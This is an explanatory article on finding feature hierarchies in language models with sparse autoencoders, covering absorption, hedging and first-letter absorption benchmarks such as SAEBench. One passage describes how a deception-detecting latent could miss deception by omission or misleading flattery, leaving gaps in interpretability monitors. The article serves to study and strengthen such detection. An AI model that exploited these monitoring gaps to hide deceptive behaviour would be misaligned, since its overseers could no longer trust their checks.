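# Finding Hierarchical Features in Language Models Without Human Labels, and the Limits of First-Letter Tests

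## What a feature hierarchy is, and what ground truth for it would be

A language model turns text into numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, have found patterns for broad concepts such as *animal* and narrow ones such as *elephant*. A feature hierarchy describes which of these patterns are more general versions of others. It is hard to extract a hierarchy from a model when nobody has listed the concepts in advance, and harder still to check that the result is right.

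### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has an activation, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers that later layers use in their computations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much interpretability work assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction in that space. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. If so, the activation at the token "elephant" is roughly a sum of different amounts of an animal direction, an elephant direction, and other directions for grammar, spelling and context. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually modelled as one of these directions.

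Models appear to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions. This is possible if the features' directions overlap slightly and only a few features are present at a time, which researchers call superposition. Superposition makes activations hard to interpret because a single number in them may not correspond to a single concept. Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to separate the features. Some researchers doubt that superposition occurs. In October 2026, Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a model's own neurons are legible enough to study directly.

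A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on activations from one layer of the language model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write it as two equations:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the activation and â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ is a simple function, most commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The list f has one entry for each unit in the dictionary. These units are called latents, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. Each latent has two vectors. Its encoder direction, a row of W_enc, determines when it fires and how strongly. Its decoder direction, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two vectors can point in different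 directions.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original activation closely while keeping few latents active at once, and these two goals conflict. Some designs limit activity with a penalty, others with a fixed cap on the number of active latents. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Chanin and colleagues worked mostly with Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, in sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In one of the smaller autoencoders that they examined closely, L0 was 59, so an average of 59 of the roughly 16,000 latents were active on each token.

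Neither training goal involves concepts or hierarchy, so a latent may or may not match a feature of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three common designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, although a fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the features.

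### Probes and feature splitting

When labels exist, researchers can look for a feature more directly by training a probe on the activations of labelled examples, such as tokens marked "animal" or "not animal". A probe is a simple linear classifier, usually a logistic regression. Its learned weights define a direction in activation space, and its score measures how well a linear boundary separates the two groups. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe identifies).

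A k-sparse probe does the same job using only k latents of an autoencoder. To choose them, Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that drives most weights towards zero. They then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train a new probe on only those. Setting k = 1 tests whether a single latent is enough to detect the whole concept.

Several latents often share one concept. In feature splitting, one latent in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower latents in a larger one, so a "math" latent might be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" latents. A k-sparse probe can detect the split, because a probe for mathematics that can use only the algebra latent will miss geometry, and its score will rise sharply once it can use both. Chanin and colleagues count a split when one extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose by inspecting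 examples. They do not consider splitting a problem in itself, since the narrower latents are still easy to identify and may be more useful than the broad one. But splitting makes a hierarchy harder to find, because the larger autoencoder may have latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics.

### Parents, children and three different hierarchies

The standard definition of a parent feature comes from logic. Feature A is the parent of feature B if A is present whenever B is, but A can also be present without B. For example, *animal* is the parent of *elephant* because every elephant is an animal, but some animals, such as giraffes, are not elephants. The relation is transitive, so *animal* is still an ancestor of *elephant* if *mammal* is added between them.

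This definition also covers relations other than "is a kind of". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), which studies autoencoders trained on images, counts *tennis racket* as a child of *tennis*, although a racket is not a sport. It also allows a concept to have several parents, so the hierarchy can be a network rather than a tree, and it requires only that the child's presence "typically" implies the parent's. These are choices about what "hierarchy" should mean, and a method that finds good pairs under one choice can look poor under another.

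The definition also doesn't specify whether the hierarchy is a fact about the world, about the model's representation, or about the latents of one particular autoencoder. Discussions often conflate the three.

The hierarchy in the world is the one that reference works record. WordNet, a lexical database, files words under more general words, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses it as a working definition of semantic hierarchy. The paper attributes the hierarchical arrangement inside language models to how often words appear near one another in text. If that is right, a model's arrangement of animals can differ from a biologist's wherever two kinds of animal appear near the same words.

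Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fitted linear maps from the activation of a child term to that of its parent, and used them to extract parents from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For "dolphin", the maps correctly gave Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but at the higher level they gave fish instead of mammal. This is wrong about dolphins, but it might accurately describe how the model represents them, or the maps might be at fault. There is some evidence that the maps are at fault, because Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

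Even when a method correctly decodes a hierarchy from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. With Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the same method identified the right parent for organisms about 80 per cent of the time. But when Sakata and colleagues pushed activations along the directions they had found, the model came to favour the intended new parent in only 12 per cent of cases.

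The hierarchy among latents is different again, because it depends on how one autoencoder divided up the activations. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Another latent in the same dictionary fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Whenever the political latent fires, the time latent also fires, though only weakly. Under the definition, the political latent is therefore a child of the time latent. A hierarchy of meanings would not place party politics under time, and there is little reason to think that the language model does.

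The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model may represent both *animal* and *elephant* while the animal latent does not activate on elephants, an effect known as absorption. The latents then violate the implication from *elephant* to *animal*, which holds both in the model and in the world.

### What people want the hierarchy for

One reason to want the hierarchy is that it would group latents under general headings, which people could browse. Without it, a dictionary of 65,000 latents is an unordered list, and anyone who wants to know what it contains has to go through it entry by entry or rely on search.

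A hierarchy could also make models easier to control. Researchers can steer a model's output by changing its activations as it runs, for example by adding a latent's decoder direction. But a broad concept may be spread over dozens of latents. Grandien and colleagues point out that strengthening or suppressing such a concept currently requires finding and adjusting each latent, whereas with a hierarchy one could select the parent and have the change carry down to its descendants.

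For safety, the most important reason to want a feature hierarchy is that latents may be used as detectors. Suppose a latent seems to track deception because it fires on outright lies in every example an analyst checks. Deception by omission and flattery meant to mislead may have their own latents, and the general latent may not fire when those do. Someone who monitors only the general latent would then miss whole categories of deception, and the examples on which it fires would not reveal the gap. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behaviour as areas where such gaps matter, because users need confidence that a latent tracks the behaviour fully. A reliable list of a concept's children would at least show which narrower cases to check.

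Autoencoders are no longer the obvious centre of this work. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term agenda of decomposing models into interpretable components, which autoencoders serve, towards research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. The problem of gaps is not limited to autoencoders, however. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a model's own neurons as detectors of harmful text, which requires neither a trained dictionary nor labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron that responds to deception in general could have the same gaps as a latent.

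### Two kinds of missing ground truth

Ground truth is an independent record for checking a result. Checking a feature hierarchy requires two such records, and for most concepts neither exists. The first would list the features present in each input, and the second would list each feature's parents.

If we had a complete record of the inputs on which each feature is present, we could largely work out which features are parents of which. For example, we could check whether *animal* is present at every token where *elephant* is. But this requires labels for both features across a large body of text, and nobody has such labels for tens of thousands of features. Coincidences in the text could also produce false parents. If every mention of glaciers in the sample came from travel writing, *glacier* would look like a child of *travel*.

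Knowing the parents helps even less with the record of inputs. Everyone agrees that elephants are animals, so a reader of "The elephant drank, and then it left" knows that "it" refers to an animal. But this doesn't show whether the model represents *animal* at that token. If the animal latent is inactive there, an analyst cannot tell whether the latent has failed or the feature was absent.

The amount of missing ground truth varies with the subject. First letters became the standard test material because spelling supplies both records: anyone can list the tokens that begin with S, and "short" is always among them. For animals or places, a reference work gives a rough guide to the inputs and lists the parents as they are in the world, though not necessarily in the model. For deception, there is no accepted list of subtypes, and people disagree about whether a given evasive answer counts as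 deception.

Grandien and colleagues found that the literature has no agreed requirements for a good hierarchy and relies heavily on hand-picked examples. Earlier studies that did compare their results with a true hierarchy typically used small, synthetic datasets.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can choose the features of synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a generator. Its standard version has 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. To produce an artificial activation, the generator picks a set of features to fire, sets to zero any child whose parent is inactive, keeps at most one child of each parent (an animal is not both a dog and a bird), and adds up the remaining directions.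 An autoencoder trained on these activations can be checked against the true directions, the inputs on which each feature fires, and the parent of every child. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same generator, arguing that an autoencoder's true quality can be computed only with synthetic models.

None of the designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested recovered the planted features perfectly. They treat the benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because the features of a real language model may be arranged quite differently from the trees the benchmark's designers chose, in which each child has one parent and siblings never occur together.

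## Why sparse training makes parent latents go silent

Every active latent adds to an autoencoder's training loss. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so when the child is present, one latent that represents both can give the same reconstruction as two separate latents, with a lower loss. Training therefore tends to produce absorption, in which the child latent includes the parent's direction and the parent latent does not fire when the child is present. In the best-known case, a latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short".

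### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in an artificial setting small enough to inspect completely. They chose four perpendicular feature directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. Each activation was the sum of the directions of the features present. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these activations, using an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of all the latents' activations.

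When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Each latent's encoder and decoder matched the same single feature. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing: one of the rare features could now occur only when the common feature was present, although it still appeared on 5 per cent of inputs. This made the common feature its parent. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features, but the other two latents came out like this:

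| Latent | When it fires | What it adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | Parent present and child absent | Parent's direction |
| Child latent | Child present | Parent's direction plus child's direction |

The parent latent has the right decoder but the wrong encoder, and the child latent has the right encoder but the wrong decoder. If the features were *animal* and *elephant*, the parent latent would add a pure *animal* direction but would not fire on elephants, an exception visible only in its firing pattern.

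This setting has no superposition or noise and has exactly as many latents as features. Absorption therefore does not depend on the complications of a real language model.

### Why absorption lowers the cost

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption reduces the training cost. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, and let z₁ and z₂ be the activations of the two latents. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

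- The parent latent has encoder f₁ − δf₂ and decoder f₁.
- The child latent has encoder f₂ and decoder f₂ + δf₁.

At δ = 0 both latents match their features, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder and the input, with negative values set to zero. Because the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other.

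If only the parent is present, the input is f₁. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the reconstruction is f₁, which is correct. If both are present, the input is f₁ + f₂. Then z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ terms cancel, so this reconstruction is also correct. When neither feature is present, both latents are silent. The child never occurs without the parent, so there are no other cases to check. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, and minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the true features.

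The L1 penalty does depend on δ. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. The activations add up to 2 − δ when both are present and to 1 when the parent is alone, so the expected cost is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

In the four-feature experiment p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20. The cost falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

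Part of this saving comes from the way the proof is set up. The child latent's decoder, f₂ + δf₁, has length √(1 + δ²), which is more than 1 whenever there is any absorption. A longer decoder gives the same output from a smaller activation, so an autoencoder could reduce its L1 cost just by lengthening its decoders. Training set-ups commonly prevent this by holding every decoder at length 1. To apply that rule here, divide the child latent's decoder by √(1 + δ²) and multiply its encoder by the same amount. The reconstruction does not change, but z₂ is now √(1 + δ²) when the child is present, and the expected cost becomes

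p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

The slope of this penalty is p₁₁(δ/√(1 + δ²) − 1), which is negative for every δ because δ is always smaller than √(1 + δ²). Full absorption still gives the lowest penalty, but the penalty falls only to about 0.271. On a unit square, two separate latents reach the corner f₁ + f₂ along two sides, a distance of 2, while the absorbing latent takes the diagonal, about 1.41. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a forum post on the same experiment, gives sample activations that fit this version. With both features present, the parent latent was at 0 and the child latent at 1.42.

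The proof compares solutions within one family and does not show that training will find the one with the lowest loss. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that when concepts form a hierarchy, absorbing solutions can be partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the error. Training can get stuck at such points, which helps explain why absorption persists. But their analysis treats features as if they occurred one at a time and includes no L1 penalty, so it does not explain why training would favour absorption.

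Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in an autoencoder that capped the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. They used twelve features: a parent present on 40 per cent of inputs, a child present on 60 per cent of those, and ten independent features each present on 15 per cent of inputs. These probabilities give an average of 2.14 features per input, but the cap allowed an average of only two active latents. With full absorption, one latent represents both parent and child when they occur together, so the average number of latents needed falls to 1.9. The autoencoder could then reconstruct every feature within the cap. The experiment does not show whether absorption would also occur under a looser cap.

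When two independent features occur together, a single latent for the pair would also reduce the number of active latents. But each feature also occurs alone and needs its own latent for those inputs, so the latent for the pair would be an extra one. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so its latent can include the parent's direction and still represent every input where the child occurs.

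Another post, *Broken Latents*, tested the effect of extra latents by giving an autoencoder eight latents for four independent features. One latent came to represent two of the features together, and the separate latents for those two went silent when it fired. Holes like those caused by absorption can therefore appear without a hierarchy, although *Broken Latents* considers it unlikely that an autoencoder for a large language model would ever have extra latents.

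### When the child does not fully determine the parent

In the basic experiment, every feature has a fixed strength and the child always occurs with the parent. Real features probably vary in strength, and many associations have exceptions. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested both variable strengths and exceptions. In the test with exceptions, the child occurred with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent.

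| Setting | Features present | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | Both, parent at 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| | Both, parent at 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| | Both, parent at 0.75 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Child sometimes alone, weaker L1 penalty | Both | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| | Child only | 0 | 0.93 |
| Child sometimes alone, stronger L1 penalty | Both | 0 | 1.40 |
| | Child only | 0 | 0.70 |

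When the parent feature's strength varies, the child latent still adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction. The parent latent supplies whatever is missing, so it fires weakly when the parent feature is strong and not at all when the feature is weak. This is a form of soft absorption, and a test that checks only whether the parent latent fired would miss much of it.

When the child feature sometimes appears without the parent, the result depends on the sparsity penalty. Under the weaker penalty, the parent latent still fired alongside the child latent, at 0.61 instead of 1. Under a penalty four times as strong, it stopped firing, but reconstruction became less accurate. If the child latent's decoder is an even mix of the two directions, as its activation of 1.40 suggests, then its activation of 0.70 when only the child is present reconstructs half of the child and half of the absent parent.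 Such inputs are rare, so under a strong enough penalty the gain in sparsity outweighs this error. Absorption can therefore affect pairs that do not meet the strict definition of parent and child.

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so one remedy is to force them to be identical. In the same post, this removed absorption completely, even with ten features in nine dimensions. But *Broken Latents* reports that autoencoders of this kind, trained on Gemma 2 2B, still had similar problems. A likely reason is that they had fewer latents than features, which also made the remedy fail in the paper's toy experiments.

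### Feature hedging

A shortage of latents causes a different kind of mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso studied it in *Feature Hedging* (2025), starting with two features and a single latent. When the features were independent, the latent represented one and ignored the other, which is the ideal result. When the second feature was a child of the first, the latent pointed mostly along the parent but also contained about a quarter as much of the child.

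The cause is the reconstruction error, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. The probabilities were the same as before, 0.05 for both features and 0.20 for the parent alone. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child every time, for an average squared error of 0.05. Turning it towards the child by an angle θ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone and better when both are present. The average error becomes

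p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is smallest when tan 2θ = 2p₁₁/p₁₀, which here makes θ about 13 degrees. The latent then contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, close to the measured quarter, and the error falls to about 0.038. The effect is called hedging because representing both features partly right gives a lower error than representing one exactly.

Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not hierarchical. In another run, the second feature was present 20 per cent of the time when the first was present and 10 per cent of the time when it was absent. The single latent again mixed the two features unless the L1 penalty was high. When the probabilities were reversed, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not prevent this. With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features in both cases.

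Shrinking an autoencoder's dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and enlarging it does the reverse. This tradeoff also complicates Matryoshka training, which builds small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep parent latents active. Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption gives the parent latent a faulty encoder and the child latent a mixed decoder.

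To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, then continued training both these and unmodified copies. If the old latents had contained traces of features that now had their own latents, their decoders should shift along the new latents' directions. The decoders did shift along those directions, and by more than they shifted along random ones. The effect was strongest in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

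In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. Of the old latents, the one that lost the most of this new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. They interpret the pair as a likely hierarchy because "rel" can also link things other than stylesheets. That is plausible, but their experiments show that correlation alone could produce the same shift.

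In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder with a latent for every feature can still mix features in a similar way if its L0 is too low. They built activations from five features, with an average of two present at a time, and made one feature positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and its latents for the other four features each took on part of the correlated feature. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present but L0 was only 5. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for one built from the true features, so training favored the wrong directions.

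Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have an L0 that is too low. If so, many latents contain traces of other features that merely tend to occur alongside their own. Finding some *travel* in the decoder of a *glacier* latent would then be weak evidence that *travel* is its parent.

### What is left of the hierarchy

The simplest way to look for a parent is to check which latents fire whenever the child latent does. Grandien and colleagues call this property activation implication and measure it as the probability that the parent latent is active given that the child latent is. This probability is also called activation coverage. In the four-feature experiment, it is 100 per cent for the parent and child features but zero for the latents that the autoencoder learned.

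This is lower than for two unrelated features. If the child were independent of the parent, their latents would fire together on about a quarter of the child's firings, because the parent is common. After absorption they never fire together, so they look like mutually exclusive concepts, such as *dog* and *bird*. Ranking pairs of latents by coverage would therefore put this true parent and child below unrelated pairs.

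To preserve the parent-child relation, an autoencoder would have to fire both latents on every input that contains the child. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this can increase the sparsity penalty. Sparse training can therefore erase the co-firing that would show how the candidate features are related. The child latent's decoder still contains the parent's direction, but features that are only correlated can leave similar traces in each other.

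## How the first-letter test works and what it found

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model with a test based on the first letters of words. The test checks, for example, whether a latent that seems to detect words starting with S fires on all of them. For words the first latent misses, the test checks whether another latent supplies the information that they start with S.

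### The spelling task and its probes

The test uses words that are single tokens containing only English letters, with an optional leading space. Each prompt starts with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unfinished line, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". Chanin and colleagues ran most of the test on Gemma 2 2B, which names first letters well regardless of token length, although its accuracy at spelling out whole words falls as the words get longer.

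Researchers record the activation at the token "dog" rather than at the end of the prompt. Later layers copy the first letter from there to the final position, where the model gives its answer.

For each of the 26 letters, they then train a probe on 80 per cent of the tokens and keep the other 20 per cent for evaluating both the probes and the autoencoders. The probes test whether the model's activations contain the first letter, which spelling alone cannot show. If the probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S, the activation contains that information, so its absence cannot explain why an S latent fails to activate. The probe also gives each letter a direction to compare with those of the latents.

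### Choosing the latents for each letter

Chanin and colleagues next looked for the latents that represent each letter. They first looked for the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For each letter, one latent or at most a few stood out clearly from the rest. Choosing the latent with a 1-sparse probe instead gave nearly identical results.

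A letter may be split across several latents, so testing only one may not be enough. In one layer-0 autoencoder, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". A test that used only latent 7112 would count every capital L as a failure, even though latent 7657 represents it. Chanin and colleagues therefore check for splits with k-sparse probes, increasing k from 1 to 15, and add each latent that passes the 0.03 threshold to the letter's set.

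For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, every extra latent added less than 0.01. The paper reports that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 detects splits well.

The test then collects the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the latents in the letter's set. These tokens are only candidates for absorption, because a latent can also miss a word when it is a poor detector and no other latent has taken its place.

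### The word "short"

An example from layer 3, in the smaller autoencoder with an L0 of 59, shows how Chanin and colleagues tell the two apart. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fires on every S word except "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", and nothing in those examples suggests that it is related to spelling.

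The decoder direction of latent 1085, however, has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe. This is small but unlikely to be chance, because activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Latent 6510's cosine with the probe is about five times as large. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so each adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

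This does not yet show that the model uses the S direction from latent 1085. To find out, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. They replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and added back the reconstruction error, so that the replacement itself changed nothing. Their measure of the output was

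m = g[y] − (1/25) Σ g[l]

Here g[y] is the logit of the correct letter, the raw score the model gives it as the next token. The sum covers the 25 wrong letters. A fall in m means the model favours the correct letter less strongly.

Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on this measure, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The model therefore relied on latent 1085 to name the letter, but perhaps on a part of its direction other than the S component. Chanin and colleagues then removed the S component, which lies along the probe direction, from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on the S component that latent 1085 had absorbed.

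### The absorption rate

To measure absorption across a whole autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues run a similar ablation on all the candidate tokens, or on a random 200 if a letter has more than that. Ablating every latent separately would be slow, so they estimate the effects with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to a latent as its activation rises from a baseline to its actual value. They then take the latent whose ablation lowers m the most. The token counts as absorbed if this latent passes two thresholds:

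- Its cosine with the letter's probe is above 0.025.
- Its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.

The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens of that letter that the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the S latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass both thresholds. The absorption rate is then 6 per cent. The rate does not include the other 90 misses, so a latent can have a low absorption rate and still be a poor detector.

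Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results from any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any required lead over the runner-up between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine threshold is mainly a quick filter. About one random direction in nine would pass it by chance in 2,304 dimensions, so the evidence for absorption comes mostly from the ablation. When they compared the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter, the pattern of results was almost the same and the rates were slightly higher.

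### Results from 2024

None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders matched the probes at detecting first letters. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while at high L0 they caught most of the right words but also fired on many others. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those values aren't right for every feature, since the best L0 differed even between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

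Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by editing the letter latents. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength on words starting with that letter. In the best autoencoders, from layers 7 to 9, this replaced much of the original answer on average, but it changed the answer completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since setting the true letter's latent to zero does nothing on a word where it was already zero.

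The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a few they trained themselves on two other open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the ones they trained used a fixed cap on active latents rather than an L1 penalty. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers concluded that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem.

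The test can miss absorption in the later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the model moves information about the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, even if absorption has occurred, so Chanin and colleagues used the metric only up to layer 17.

They also think the rate is probably an underestimate in the layers where it works. It counts a token only if the letter latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates, so it misses soft absorption and cases where several latents share the letter's direction. This strictness suited their aim of proving that absorption exists. It makes the rate less suitable for comparing autoencoders, because a new design could lower its rate just by spreading the letter over two latents instead of one.

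### How SAEBench changed the metric

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the test one of eight standard evaluations for autoencoders. Chanin also worked on this version, which adopts changes that the 2024 paper suggested. It keeps the same probes and the 0.03 threshold for splits, but limits k to 10. The main change was to replace ablation with a calculation of how much each latent adds along the letter's direction.

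| | Test of 2024 | SAEBench version |
|---|---|---|
| Letter latents on an absorbed token | All silent | May still fire |
| Absorbing latents | One dominant latent | Any number |
| Evidence of absorption | Effect on the model's answer | Contribution along the probe direction |
| Layers | 0 to 17 in Gemma 2 2B | All |
| Result for one token | Yes or no | Fraction from 0 to 1 |

A latent's contribution is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the probe direction. Let M be the total contribution of the letter latents and A the total contribution of the absorbing latents. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than the activation's own component along the probe direction, the token's score is

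A / (A + M)

All other tokens score 0, and the final score is the average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose an activation has 10 units of the S direction. The S latent supplies 6, and two other latents supply 3 and 1. This token scores 4/10, or 0.4. The 2024 test would record no absorption, because the S latent fired.

Karvonen and colleagues made the change because inspection by hand had shown that soft absorption and shared absorption were common. In some autoencoders, most cases involved one or both. After the change, however, the score no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. The second ablation of latent 1085 provided that evidence for "short", but the SAEBench version has no equivalent.

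The new score can also count latents that have little to do with the letter. The method can require a minimum cosine and a minimum share of the letter's direction, and can limit the number of absorbing latents, but the published settings turn all three off, so any active latent outside the letter's set counts as absorbing if it points even slightly along the probe direction. Chance overlaps probably don't dominate the score, because they should add up as more latents become active, and Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0.

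They applied the test to a collection of more than 200 autoencoders with seven designs and three dictionary sizes. As in 2024, absorption was worse in larger dictionaries. Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption and deteriorated only slightly with size. The worst results came from ReLU autoencoders, the original design with an L1 penalty. (The charts in *SAEBench* show one minus the absorption score, so higher is better there, whereas most other papers report the score itself.)

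These results are for Gemma 2 2B. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the evaluations that use labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent spelling and other labelled concepts less robustly. If so, a score on a small model reflects the model's weakness at spelling as well as the quality of the autoencoder.

### First letters as the standard measure

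Papers that propose new autoencoders still usually measure absorption with first-letter tests. In 2025, Chanin and colleagues used the SAEBench version in their work on hedging. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes latents that can take negative as well as positive values, copied all of SAEBench's settings. *AdaptiveK* (2025) compared its absorption results directly with those published for SAEBench's autoencoders, which were trained on about 2,000 times as much data.

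Researchers continued to use first-letter tests in 2026. Cao and colleagues used them to evaluate autoencoders that build a hierarchy during training, although they were looking for hierarchies of meaning. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 small, which is close in size to Pythia-160M, so the doubts about small models may apply there too. *C²R* (2026) ran SAEBench on its own method and four existing designs at four levels of sparsity. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also used SAEBench, to study autoencoders for language models with some of their weights removed.

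*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) is a partial exception because it also compares absorption for families of related concepts.

First-letter tests are popular partly because they are convenient. SAEBench takes about 26 minutes to measure absorption in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents on one consumer graphics card, after about half an hour of preparation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that metrics based on labelled concepts cover only a small share of what a model represents. Results for spelling also may not apply to other concepts.

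Papers that use the same standard task sometimes define absorption differently. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* explains the SAEBench score with an example in which the S latent misses three of ten tokens and other latents cover them, for a score of 30 per cent. The example counts only missed tokens, as the 2024 test did, whereas the published formula also gives partial scores to tokens on which the S latent fires. *AdaptiveK* distinguishes an absorption fraction from a "full absorption" rate, which is the share of tokens with extreme absorption. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

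### A second look at the same autoencoders

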